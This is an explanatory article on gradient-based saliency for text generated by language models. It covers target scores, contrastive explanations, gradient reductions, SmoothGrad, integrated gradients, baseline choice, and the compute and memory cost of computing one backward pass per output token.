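# Gradient-based saliency for generated text, and the cost of one backward pass per output token

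## What it means to attribute a generated token to the prompt

Gradient-based saliency estimates how much each part of a language model's prompt affected the text the model generated. It gives every token (a word or fragment of a word) in the prompt a score, and a large score means that the output depended heavily on that token. The technique comes from image classification, where a saliency map highlights the pixels that most affect the label a network assigns to a picture. One map is enough for a classifier because it produces one label per picture, but a language model generates hundreds or thousands of tokens, each of which can depend on a different part of the prompt.

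### From text to log-probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token in the vocabulary has an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. The original transformer of 2017 used 512 numbers per token, and current models use several thousand. Because text enters the network only as embeddings, we can change a number in the embedding of "Peru" by one percent and recompute the output. Gradients depend on small changes like this, which we can't make to the word itself.

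The model uses the embeddings of all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary cut down to four words, where "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, the software picks one token from this distribution, appends it to the input and runs the model again to get the next distribution.

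Saliency methods usually work with the natural logarithm of a probability, called the log-probability. It is about −0.82 for "all" and −2.53 for "that"; a probability of 1 would give 0. Logarithms are convenient because the probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-probability is the sum of their log-probabilities.

### Scoring a finished response

Saliency analysis starts once the response exists. The first step is a forward pass, which is one run of the model over a token sequence, from the embeddings to the predictions. The input is the prompt followed by the response. Feeding in a fixed text like this is called teacher forcing, a term from training, where, as Jurafsky and Martin explain, the model receives the correct history at each position instead of its own earlier guesses. In attribution, the history is whatever the model wrote, right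 or wrong. *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that works this way, taking a prompt, a fixed response and a choice of response tokens to explain. The procedure is the same whether the software originally chose the most probable token or drew one at random, although an unlikely draw has a low log-probability.

Generating the response took one step per token, but scoring it takes a single pass. This is possible because the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, makes a prediction at every position in the sequence, not only the last. In the transformer chapter of the same textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe a mask that stops each position from using later ones, so the prediction at position 10 depends only on tokens 1 to 10 and doesn't change when token 11 is added. During generation,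 the model has to make that prediction before token 11 exists. Once the response is finished, all its tokens are known, so the hardware can compute every position in parallel.

Let N be the number of prompt tokens and M the number of generated tokens that someone wants to explain. If those are the whole response, the prediction at position N concerns the first generated token, the prediction at position N + 1 concerns the second, and so on, so one forward pass yields all M log-probabilities. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, add them up to get one number for a complete response:

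F = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + …

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the first two generated tokens, and the sum has one term for each of the M tokens. The target score is the number whose dependence on the input we want to measure, and it can be either the whole sum or one of its terms. A target token is a generated token whose prediction we want to explain, and the source tokens are the tokens before it, which receive the importance scores.

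### Gradients and the backward pass

The forward pass gives the target score but doesn't show how that score depends on the prompt. A crude way to measure this is to change one number in one embedding very slightly, run the model again, and divide the change in the score by the change in the number, which gives a slope. Repeating this for every number in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, with 4,000 numbers each, would take four million runs.

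The full list of these slopes is the gradient, and a single backward pass computes it for every source token. The pass starts at the target score and works back through the network, layer by layer, to the embeddings. At each layer, it combines the slopes already computed for the layer's output with the slopes of the layer's own calculation, using values from the forward pass.

A backward pass covers only one target score. That is enough for training, which averages the prediction errors of all tokens into one number and needs only the slopes of that average. (Training also uses the slopes to adjust the model's weights, which saliency analysis leaves unchanged.) But explaining each of M target tokens separately involves M scores, so the straightforward method runs M backward passes.

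A gradient also needs interpretation, because it contains thousands of slopes per token that a formula must condense into one saliency score. Each slope describes the effect of a tiny change, whereas people usually want to know what would have happened without the word. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) defines tokens as influencing a generation if removing them would substantially affect it. A saliency score based on the gradient only estimates that effect, and the estimate can be wrong. Liang and colleagues make the same point geometrically. The gradient is the tangent to a curve at the present input, while masking a word jumps to another point on the curve, which the tangent may miss by a wide margin.

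### The attribution matrix

Suppose the prompt is "Capital of Peru" and the model responds "is Lima". If each word is one token, the prompt has N = 3 tokens and the response has M = 2. An attribution matrix has one row for each target token and one column for each source token. The scores below are invented.

| Target token | Capital | of | Peru | is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **is** | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | – |
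| **Lima** | 0.9 | −0.1 | 2.4 | 0.1 |

Each row explains one prediction. The model wrote "Lima" mostly because of "Peru" and partly because of "Capital". A positive score means the source token made the target token more likely, and a negative score means it made the target less likely, although some scoring formulas give only a size and no sign. The word "is" appears twice because it is the target in the first row and a source for later tokens. Its source cell in the first row is empty because the mask prevents a token from affecting its own prediction.

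*Inseq* (2023), an attribution library, produces such a matrix for generated text by running one backward pass per output token, which takes a lot of computation. Summarizing the whole response in a single row would take less. Adding up the columns here gives 1.4 for "Capital", 0.2 for "of" and 2.6 for "Peru". These sums fairly describe what the response as a whole depended on, but they don't show that "Peru" hardly mattered to "is".

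Real matrices are too large to read, so people group the cells. A prompt of 1,000 tokens and a response of 5,000 give five million cells in the prompt columns and about 12.5 million more for the effect of earlier response tokens on later ones. Tenney and colleagues sum scores over words, sentences or paragraphs of the source text. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) also groups tokens on the target side, explaining one statement in the response, a run of consecutive tokens, at a time. The columns for earlier output matter most with models that write out long reasoning before they answer. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides the sequence into input, reasoning and final output because the answer's scores tend to be concentrated on the reasoning instead of the prompt.

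### Influence, citation and training data

Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) complained in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* that two research communities were using "attribution" for entirely separate techniques. Saliency adds a third meaning. In the example, one could ask which words in the context led the model to write "Lima", which passage a reader should check to confirm that Lima is the capital of Peru, or which training documents are responsible for the model's ability to answer. Gradient-based saliency addresses only the first question.

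Asking which passage to check is a question about citation. It is easy to confuse with influence because both questions are answered by pointing to part of the context. Cohen-Wang and colleagues explain the difference with the case of a model that misinterprets a fact in the context and writes something false. Nothing in the context supports the false statement, so there is nothing to cite, but the misinterpreted fact still caused it, and a good influence score would identify that fact.

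A citation can also be correct even if the cited document did not influence the answer. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, give the example of a model that answers "Berlin" to a question about the capital of Germany and cites a document that says so. The model may have used the document, or it may have answered from its weights and then attached a matching document, which they call post-rationalization. The output is identical in both cases. In their experiments, up to 57% of citations were post-rationalized.

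Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a smaller model and a better control. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. They then copied four words of that answer into another document in the context, the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, even though the Ledger article was still available. The citation moved this way for 14.0% and 14.8% of claims on two of their Wikipedia-based question sets, 9.1% on a third, and 2.9% on a set drawn from other web pages. These rates exclude citations that the model would have given to the altered passage anyway. The earlier experiments reported raw rates, so the figures are not directly comparable. Even at the lower rates, a citation written by the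 model is poor evidence of what the model used.

Conversely, a passage can support the answer but have almost no influence on it. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, describe software documentation stating that a command works in version 1 of a library. If the model's weights already contain this fact, deleting the passage changes nothing and the passage scores near zero. They consider this a failure because they think a method should credit a passage for the knowledge it carries. That seems too harsh on influence scores, since the passage made no difference to the output. But they are right about the practical danger, because a reader who sees only the near-zero score cannot tell a redundant passage from an irrelevant one and may throw away the evidence needed to check the answer.

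Training-data attribution assigns scores to training examples rather than to the context, and treats the prompt as part of the behavior under investigation. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for such methods, gives the example of finding the training examples that contributed most to a model's toxic output. The term "contributive attribution" has been used for both training data and context. Worledge and colleagues use it mainly for influential training data, in contrast to "corroborative attribution" for supporting sources. A year later, Cohen-Wang and colleagues adopted both terms but applied "contributive" to the context.

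### What the scores are for, and how to check them

The most direct use is debugging a prompt. Tenney and colleagues describe a developer whose prompt contains three worked examples of restaurant recommendations. Asked about quiche Lorraine for a customer who cannot eat eggs, the model replies that it is "worth trying". The saliency display highlights a line in the second example, which notes that a soup contains onions, which the customer dislikes. The next line recommends the soup anyway, apparently because of a copy-and-paste error. The scores pointed to the line beside the mistake, and the developer found the mistake by reading on. The tool's designers promise little more than this, describing most methods of this kind as useful heuristics that do not causally predict what a model will do. Other uses include finding malicious text planted in a document and pruning a long context to its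 influential parts before asking again. Both teams led by Cohen-Wang found that pruning improved answers to questions, though they used scores based on removing text or on learned attention weights, not gradients.

Researchers check saliency scores in two main ways. A deletion test removes the highest-scored source tokens and measures how far the target score falls. A recovery test inserts known evidence into the context, such as one relevant sentence among pages of filler, and counts how many of its tokens are among the highest-scored.

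## How a gradient becomes a score for each prompt token

To score the prompt tokens for one generated token, we choose a target score, back-propagate from it to the embeddings, and reduce the gradient at each token to a single number. Software does the back-propagation automatically, but we have to choose the target score and the reduction, and different choices can rank the same two tokens in opposite orders.

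### Choosing the target score

The last layer of a language model computes a raw number for every token in the vocabulary, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. If z is the logit of the target token and p is its probability, then

log p = z − log(e^z₁ + e^z₂ + …)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The target score can be the logit, the probability or the log-probability.

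The logit is the simplest of these, and *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) uses it in one of its methods. Its drawback is that only the differences between logits affect the output. If a prompt token raises every logit by 5, including the target's, the model's predictions don't change. The log-probability avoids this problem because the second term in the formula cancels any shift that all the logits share.

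Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, applied their method to the probability of each output token in a translation system. The gradient of the probability is p times the gradient of the log-probability. For a single target token, this scales every source token's gradient equally, so their order doesn't change. The factor matters when comparing or adding up several target tokens. A surprising token with a probability of 0.01 would have its whole row of the attribution matrix shrunk a hundredfold, and would barely count in the column sums.

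Log-probabilities have the opposite weakness, giving small scores when the model is confident. The gradient of log p equals (1 − p) times the difference between the gradient of the target's logit and the weighted average gradient of the other tokens' logits. At a probability of 0.99, the factor (1 − p) is 0.01, so every score in the row is small even if the prediction depends heavily on one word. The log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), have the same gradient without the (1 − p) factor.

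### Contrasting two candidate tokens

The next token has to satisfy many requirements, including grammar, topic and tone, and a single target score mixes the evidence for all of them. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) introduced a way to separate this evidence. In one example, GPT-2 continues the prompt "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary gradient scores are often highest for the word just before the predicted one, which here is "from". That word explains why the next word ends in "-ing", but not why the model predicts "barking" rather than "crying" or "walking".

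Yin and Neubig therefore subtract the score of an alternative token, the foil, from the score of the token the model chose:

F = score("barking") − score("crying")

With this target, "dog" gets a high score, because dogs bark more often than they cry. When the foil is "walking", the important word is "stop", since people usually want to stop a dog from doing something annoying. Logits and log-probabilities give the same result here, because they differ by a term that is the same for both tokens and cancels. The subtraction adds no backward pass, since F is still a single number.

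Choosing the foil is difficult. *Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Prompting in Large Language Models via Gradient-based Feature Attributions* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) used the opposite label as the foil for questions with two possible answers, such as "positive" and "negative". For mathematics and multiple-choice questions it used the correct answer, so there was no contrast when the model was right.

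Long outputs make the foil harder to choose, because the error may begin well before the final answer. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the earliest token at which a response went wrong, and accepted a foil only if substituting it put the model back on a correct path. They also required the wrong token's logit to exceed the foil's by more than 1, a gap that corresponds to odds of about 2.7 to 1. These rules gave usable pairs for 40.7% of failures on a set of mathematics problems and 17.0% on a set of long tasks for AI agents. They then traced the contrast with relevance propagation, a modified backward pass, rather than plain gradients. A contrast gives a clear explanation when there is a clear alternative token, but most failures in their data had none that met these rules.

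The two candidates can also be whole responses. *GRAINS* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of preferred and dispreferred responses to the same prompt, such as a harmless and a toxic one. The target is the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the dispreferred one, so a prompt token with a strongly negative score pushes the model toward the dispreferred one.

Sometimes a single token is a poor target. A model translating a sentence may have several good ways to continue it, so explaining only the token it picked is somewhat arbitrary. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues wanted to explain the whole set of next-token probabilities instead. They could not use the gradient of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, because the divergence between the model's prediction and itself is at its minimum, where the gradient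 is zero. Instead, they find the direction in which a small change to the model's final internal vector would alter the predictions most, and use the vector's position along that direction as the target score. Another of their targets is the vector's length, which controls how sharply the probabilities concentrate on a few tokens.

### From a list of slopes to one number

Call a source token's embedding e and its gradient g, which has one slope for each number in e. The most common reductions are:

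- L1 gradient norm: |g₁| + |g₂| + …
- L2 gradient norm: √(g₁² + g₂² + …)
- Gradient × input: g₁e₁ + g₂e₂ + …

The L1 and L2 norms of the gradient measure how sensitive the target score is to a token's embedding. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues prove that the L2 norm is the largest change in the score, per unit of distance, that a very small movement of the embedding could cause. The L1 norm is the equivalent when distance is measured by the largest change to any single number in the embedding. Neither norm is ever negative, so they don't indicate whether a token made the output more or less likely. Yin and Neubig left gradient norms out of a study with human readers partly for this reason.

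Gradient × input estimates the effect of removing the token. Its justification is a first-order Taylor approximation, which treats the target score as a straight line near the current input. If the embedding changes by a small amount d, the score changes by about g · d, where the dot stands for multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. Replacing the embedding with zeros means a change of d = −e, so

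F(with the token) − F(with zeros instead) ≈ g · e

For a linear model, this approximation would be exact and would match the usual reading of a linear formula, where an input's contribution is its value times its coefficient. In a real network, −e is not a small change, so the approximation can be poor.

Suppose token A has embedding (1, 2) and gradient (0.5, −0.1), and token B has embedding (−1, 1) and gradient (0.4, 0.4).

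| Reduction | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| L1 norm | 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 |
| L2 norm | √0.26 ≈ 0.51 | √0.32 ≈ 0.57 |
| Gradient × input | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | −0.4 + 0.4 = 0 |

Both norms rank B first. Gradient × input ranks A first and gives B nothing at all.

Both rankings are valid. Token B's gradient is at right angles to its embedding, so shrinking the embedding toward zero has no effect on the target score, to a first approximation. Replacing B with a different word could still change the score a lot. If the other word's embedding were (0, 2), the change in embedding would be (1, 1) and the score would rise by about 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. The norm reflects the score's sensitivity to moving B's embedding in any direction, whereas gradient × input measures only the effect of moving it toward zero.

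Even the name "gradient × input" is ambiguous, so anyone reading a saliency map needs to know the exact formula behind it. Yin and Neubig use the name for the signed sum in the table. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, who use the method for comparison, take the L2 norm of the pairwise products instead of adding them. That gives 0.54 for A and 0.57 for B, which reverses the order again. Wu and colleagues computed the L1 norm and the signed version, each with and without a foil, on real models of up to six billion parameters and found that the methods gave significantly different values.

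### An example from clinical prediction

Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, combined a contrastive target with a dot product. They gave models a short description of a patient, including age, blood pressure and plasma glucose, and told them to classify the risk of diabetes with exactly one word, HIGH or LOW. The model can spell each answer in several ways, so the target score adds up the probabilities of the variants:

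S = log [ (p(HIGH) + p(High) + p(high) + …) / (p(LOW) + p(Low) + p(low) + …) ]

Together, these variants always received at least 98% of the probability, so S is close to the log-odds of answering HIGH. A token with a positive score pushes the model toward HIGH, and a negative score means a push toward LOW. Since the answer is a single word, one backward pass from S is enough for the whole response.

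The procedure is ordinary gradient × input, except that it replaces the embeddings with the model's internal vectors at each token's position after a given layer. It takes the dot product of each vector with its own gradient. By the middle layers, these vectors also contain information from earlier tokens, so a high score at the position of "148", the patient's glucose reading, may partly reflect the words before it.

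The published maps cover one patient and three layers of Llama-3.1-70B. After the earliest layer, the tokens with high scores included "diabetes", "pregnancies", "glucose" and "148". After the last layer, the scores had almost disappeared. The architecture would cause this drop for any patient, because after the last layer only the vector at the final position feeds into the prediction.

When the prompt included an extra sentence stating that missing a future diabetes patient is exactly as bad as flagging a healthy one, several tokens, including "148" and "diabetes", moved from supporting HIGH toward supporting LOW. The model's answers also shifted toward LOW, with a median change in S of −1.125 across all 768 patients, which cuts the odds of HIGH to about a third. The map is consistent with that shift, but it covers a single patient and can't establish that those tokens were responsible.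 Liu, Ding and colleagues present the maps as an illustration, not a statistical test.

### Noisy gradients and SmoothGrad

All these scores use the gradient at the real input, which may not be typical of the gradient at nearby points. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this for an image classifier in *SmoothGrad*. They added noise to a picture, too faint for a person to notice, and moved in small steps from the original to the noisy version. The classifier labeled every picture along the way correctly, but the gradient for a single pixel's red, green and blue values changed considerably from one step to the next. A saliency map taken at any one of these points would therefore have been partly accidental.

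Their remedy is to average. SmoothGrad makes n copies of the input, adds different random noise to each one, and computes

average gradient = (1/n) × [∇F(x + noise₁) + ∇F(x + noise₂) + … + ∇F(x + noiseₙ)]

where x is the input and ∇F is the gradient of the target score. The result is still a list of slopes for each token, so it needs a norm or a dot product to become a score. The order of operations matters. If one slope is 3 in the first copy and −2.8 in the second, the average is 0.1, and the fluctuation has mostly canceled. Taking absolute values before averaging would give 2.9 and preserve the noise.

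For images, Smilkov and colleagues judged by eye that noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and that going beyond 50 copies brought little improvement. They had no independent record of which pixels the classifier used, and they acknowledged that a noisy-looking map could accurately describe a network that relies on scattered pixels. So a smoother map, though easier to read, isn't necessarily more faithful.

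*AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the speckle that remains in SmoothGrad's maps to noisy samples that fall outside the valid range of pixel values. This should be a greater concern for text. A slightly altered pixel is usually still valid, but only the embeddings in the vocabulary correspond to real tokens, so practically every noisy copy of a prompt is an input that did not occur in training. Unlike pixel values, embeddings also have no fixed range, so noise settings that suit images give little guidance for text.

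### Saturation and integrated gradients

Averaging nearby gradients doesn't help if they are all close to zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan illustrate the problem with a function of one variable,

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

where ReLU returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. As x goes from 0 to 1, f rises steadily from 0 to 1, and then it stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so both the gradient norm and gradient × input are zero, even though f would drop from 1 to 0 if x were removed. This is saturation. The input has already had its full effect, and a little more or less of it changes nothing. In a language model, a prompt that repeats the same clue several times could produce a similar plateau.

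Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, describe the same failure through the term that a first-order approximation leaves out. For the removal of one token, the full expression is

F(with the token) − F(with zeros instead) = g · e − ½ eᵀHe

Here H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, taken at some point between the real embedding and zero. It measures curvature, or how quickly the slopes change. If g is zero, the whole effect of removing the token is in the second term, which gradient × input ignores. This term also grows with the square of the distance moved. Pramanik and colleagues therefore add an estimate of the curvature to the score.

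Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, instead collects gradients on the way to the real input. It starts from a baseline x′, a neutral input that stands for the absence of information, and moves in a straight line to the real input x. For each number k in the embeddings, the score is

IGₖ = (xₖ − x′ₖ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xₖ dα

The integral is the average slope along the line as α goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. Adding the scores of all the numbers in a token's embedding gives one signed score for the token. Nguyen and colleagues do this when they compare preferred and dispreferred responses.

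In the saturated example, the baseline is 0 and the input is 2. The slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half, so the average slope is 0.5 and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the change in f.

This agreement holds in general and is called completeness. The scores of all the inputs add up to F(x) − F(x′). If the log-probability of a target token is −0.2 with the real prompt and −9.2 with the baseline, the token scores sum to 9. Gradient × input scores don't necessarily add up to F(x) − F(x′).

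Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at a limited number of points, each of which needs its own backward pass. With five evenly spaced points ending at the real input, the example gives 0.8 instead of 1, and with 101 points it gives 0.99. With one point and a baseline of zeros, the method is the same as gradient × input. By completeness, the scores should sum to the actual difference in F, so Sundararajan and colleagues recommend comparing the two and adding points if they disagree. They found 20 to 300 points enough for most of their networks, but needed 100 to 1,000 for the translation system. Recent work often uses far fewer, which makes the check especially worthwhile. Nguyen and colleagues used five points in their experiments with text-only models, and *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026), an evaluation of models that process both pictures and text, used eight.

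Completeness guarantees the sum of the scores, but not that they are divided sensibly among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and a real input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives the whole score of 1 to the first input and nothing to the second, because the first is smaller at every point between the baseline and the real input. Yet setting either input to zero would make the output zero. A method that averages over every order of adding the inputs would give each of them 0.5, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective. The second input's score of zero is misleading if the aim is to predict the effect of deleting a single token.

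They defended their choice with axioms, properties that any good method should have, and argued that these favored the straight line over other paths from the baseline. Other researchers later found counterexamples to some of their uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) repaired the argument with four new sets of axioms, and showed for each set that integrated gradients is the only method in a certain class that satisfies it. The mathematical case is now stronger, but it still depends on accepting the axioms, and the example of the smaller input shows that a method can satisfy them and still predict the effect of a deletion poorly.

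### Choosing a baseline

Every score is relative to the baseline, so the baseline determines what the scores mean. In the saturated example, moving the baseline from 0 to 1.5 reduces the score from 1 to 0, because the function is flat between 1.5 and 2. Both scores satisfy completeness, but the first measures how much the output changes as the input moves from 0 to 2, and the second measures the change from 1.5 to 2.

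For images, a black picture is a natural baseline because it is a valid input and most people would agree that it contains no objects. Text has no obvious equivalent. Sundararajan and colleagues used a vector of zeros for each token, though they admitted that this is not a valid input for a text network. They argued that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so a vector of zeros represents a completely unimportant word. They also advised choosing a baseline whose score is near zero. This makes sense for probabilities but not for log-probabilities, where a score near zero would mean that the model already predicts the target token from the baseline with near certainty.

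Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues report that in large language models, integrated gradients from a baseline of zeros is distorted near the start of the line, where the embeddings are still tiny. They attribute the distortion mainly to attention sinks, tokens that receive a large share of the model's attention regardless of their content. The method gives gradients from this part of the line as much weight as those near the real prompt, even though they describe how the model treats inputs that no user would type.

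*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) avoids the problem by using a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in tokens that a special [MASK] token has replaced. Its [MASK] embedding therefore has a learned meaning, "no information at this position", and is a natural place to start the line. Models that generate text one token at a time usually have no such embedding, and they haven't learned to treat zeros or padding tokens (added to make sequences equally long) as signs of missing text.

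A partial solution for ordinary models is to replace only the text whose influence is in question. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* replaces the user's words with padding and leaves unchanged the special tokens that mark the structure of a conversation. The scores then describe what the user's words added to a normally formatted conversation. This baseline is closer to a real prompt, though a long run of padding tokens is still unusual in a user's message. The structural tokens always score zero because they are identical in the prompt and the baseline, so their zero scores don't mean they had no influence on the output.

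## Why one backward pass per output token is expensive

Computing saliency for a single target token takes little computation, because a backward pass takes about as much as a forward pass. But a full attribution matrix needs a backward pass for every output token. If a reasoning model writes 5,000 tokens, the matrix takes 5,000 backward passes, most of them over several thousand positions.

### Rows and columns

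We can treat a language model with a fixed response as a function from the source embeddings to M log-probabilities. Its derivatives form the Jacobian, J, a table with one row for each log-probability and one column for each number in the source embeddings. This table is usually far too large to compute directly, so software computes its product with a vector instead.

Back-propagation multiplies J from the left by a list of weights v, one for each target score:

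vᵀJ = v₁ × (row 1) + v₂ × (row 2) + …

A backward pass computes a vector–Jacobian product, which is a weighted sum of the Jacobian's rows, with one row per target. If one target has a weight of 1 and the rest have 0, the result is that target's row. If every target has a weight of 1, the result is the sum of the rows, which the next section's methods use to reduce compute. A single pass can't return two rows separately because it adds them together, and the total doesn't show which part came from which target. In the earlier example, a pass from "Lima" gives only the "Lima" row, and the scores for "is" require another pass.

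Forward-mode differentiation multiplies J from the right. It starts with a direction in which to move the embeddings, and carries the resulting small changes up through the network alongside an ordinary forward pass. At the top, it gives the effect on all M scores at once, called a Jacobian–vector product. If the direction is the embedding of "Peru", with zeros for every other token, the result is the gradient × input score of "Peru" for each target, 0.2 for "is" and 2.4 for "Lima". That is a column of the attribution matrix. (Gradient norms don't benefit, because they need the slope for each number in the embedding separately, which would take thousands of forward-mode passes per token.)

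Ablation also produces columns. We mask "Peru", run the model again over the same response, and measure how much each target token's log-probability changes. This takes one forward pass, regardless of the number of target tokens.

The full matrix therefore takes M backward passes. If we only want the prompt's columns, we can instead use N forward-mode passes or ablations. The backward passes take far less time when the output is short. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) timed several methods on IMDb, a set of film reviews to label as positive or negative. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Gradient × input took 0.63 seconds per review, while Value Zeroing, which tests the source tokens with repeated forward passes, took 45.20 seconds.

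For long outputs, removing parts of the source one at a time can take fewer passes than running a backward pass for each output token, especially if we group the source tokens. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) considers a model that writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning about a picture divided into 50 regions. Fifty forward passes, each with one region removed, are enough to estimate every region's effect on every token. Gradient-based saliency would take 2,000 backward passes, one for each token.

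### Counting the operations

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is multiplying vectors by matrices of learned parameters. For each token, the model uses every parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, so a forward pass through a model with P parameters takes about 2P operations per token. In training, a backward pass takes about twice as many, because it computes gradients for each matrix's inputs and for its parameters. Saliency needs only the gradients for the inputs, so its backward pass takes about 2P operations per token.

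The IMDb timings roughly agree with this. With the Llama model, computing scores from attention weights, which needs no backward pass, took 0.31 seconds, about half as long as the gradient methods. With Mistral-7B, the attention scores took 0.32 seconds and the gradient methods took 0.80 seconds, so the backward pass took about one and a half times as long as the forward pass.

Not every backward pass has to cover the whole sequence. Because of the mask, back-propagation from a target involves only the positions up to the one where the model predicts it, which is position N for the first response token. The total number of positions over all M passes is

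N + (N + 1) + … + (N + M − 1) ≈ MN + M²/2

and the cost is about 2P(MN + M²/2) operations.

For a model with P = 8 billion parameters, a prompt of N = 1,000 tokens and a response of M = 5,000, the separate backward passes cover 5 million plus 12.5 million positions, or 17.5 million. At 16 billion operations per position, they take 2.8 × 10¹⁷ operations. A single joint backward pass from all the targets covers 6,000 positions and takes 9.6 × 10¹³ operations, so the separate passes take about 2,900 times as many. In general, the factor is close to M when the response is much shorter than the prompt, and close to M/2 when it is much longer.

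Masking a prompt token doesn't affect the positions before it, so software can reuse their results and recompute only the rest. By the same counting as for rows, computing the columns for all N prompt tokens takes about 2P(MN + N²/2) operations, which is the row formula with N² in place of M². Columns therefore take fewer operations than rows whenever the response is longer than the prompt. In the example, they take 8.8 × 10¹⁶ operations, a bit less than a third of what the rows take.

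That advantage disappears if we also want to know how earlier response tokens affected later ones. Backward passes give those scores without extra computation, but ablations need another 5,000 columns, which brings their total to 2.9 × 10¹⁷.

These counts leave out part of the attention step, in which each position gathers weighted information from the positions before it. The number of pairs of positions grows with the square of the sequence length. *LazyFlash* (Deng, Fan and Li, 2026) counts two large matrix products over these pairs in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. Saliency can't skip any of the four, because they are all needed to compute the gradient at the embeddings and none of them computes parameter gradients.

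For a typical 8-billion-parameter model, with 36 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector, this work adds roughly 20% to the compute for the joint pass and 15% to the compute for the separate passes, so the ratio between them hardly changes. With ten times as many tokens, though, the quadratic part of a full-length backward pass would take about twice as much compute as the rest of the pass.

### Sharing the forward pass

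All M targets can share one forward pass, since teacher forcing produces every prediction at once. In practice, this can save much less than half the work of running a separate forward and backward pass for each target.

An ordinary backward call works on the stored computation graph for the entire sequence. If the target is the tenth response token, the gradients at all later positions are zero, but the software still multiplies those zeros by every matrix. Each of the 5,000 passes therefore covers 6,000 positions, for a total of 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations. Running a fresh forward pass for each target, over only the tokens before it, takes 5.6 × 10¹⁷ operations, including the backward passes. Reducing the total to 2.8 × 10¹⁷ requires both sharing one forward pass across all targets and truncating the stored graph for each target.

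The table puts these figures together, with times for an imaginary processor that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second.

| Calculation (N = 1,000, M = 5,000) | Operations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One joint backward pass | 9.6 × 10¹³ | 1 second |
| 1,000 ablations, one for each prompt token | 8.8 × 10¹⁶ | 15 minutes |
| 5,000 backward passes, cut short at each target | 2.8 × 10¹⁷ | 47 minutes |
| 5,000 backward passes over the full sequence | 4.8 × 10¹⁷ | 80 minutes |
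| 5,000 forward and backward passes, cut short | 5.6 × 10¹⁷ | 93 minutes |

The first four rows leave out the shared forward pass, which would add about one second to each.

### Memory

While generating text, a model can discard most of a layer's intermediate values once it moves on to the next layer. A backward pass needs many of those values to compute the slopes of each layer's calculation. Suppose the software stores the equivalent of 15 vectors per position in each layer. In the 36-layer model, at two bytes per number, that comes to 4.4 MB per position and about 27 GB for 6,000 positions, in addition to 16 GB for the parameters. Saliency can use less memory than training, because the input to a parameter matrix is needed only to compute slopes with respect to the parameters, and software doesn't have to store it if the parameters are marked as fixed.

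Software normally frees the stored values once a backward pass has used them. To run thousands of backward passes from the same forward pass, we have to tell it to keep them, so they occupy memory until the last pass is finished. We can instead store fewer values and recompute the missing ones during each backward pass. This adds at most about one forward pass of computation for a joint backward pass, but up to one per target for separate passes, which can double the total computation.

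Recomputation works well when there is only one backward pass to run. Liang and colleagues recompute one layer at a time, reusing the same working memory for each. On 16 retrieval and question-answering examples with the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, peak memory was 18.76 GB, including the model. The two forward passes and one modified backward pass took 11.40 seconds in total for all 16 examples.

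The gradients also take up memory. A backward pass returns thousands of gradient values for each source token, which the software should reduce to one score before it starts on the next target. Pan and colleagues note that simple implementations often keep the full vector for every pair of target and source tokens. With 5,000 targets, 6,000 positions and 4,096 numbers per vector, these vectors would take up about 246 GB. If each vector is reduced to one score, the whole attribution matrix takes up well under 1 GB.

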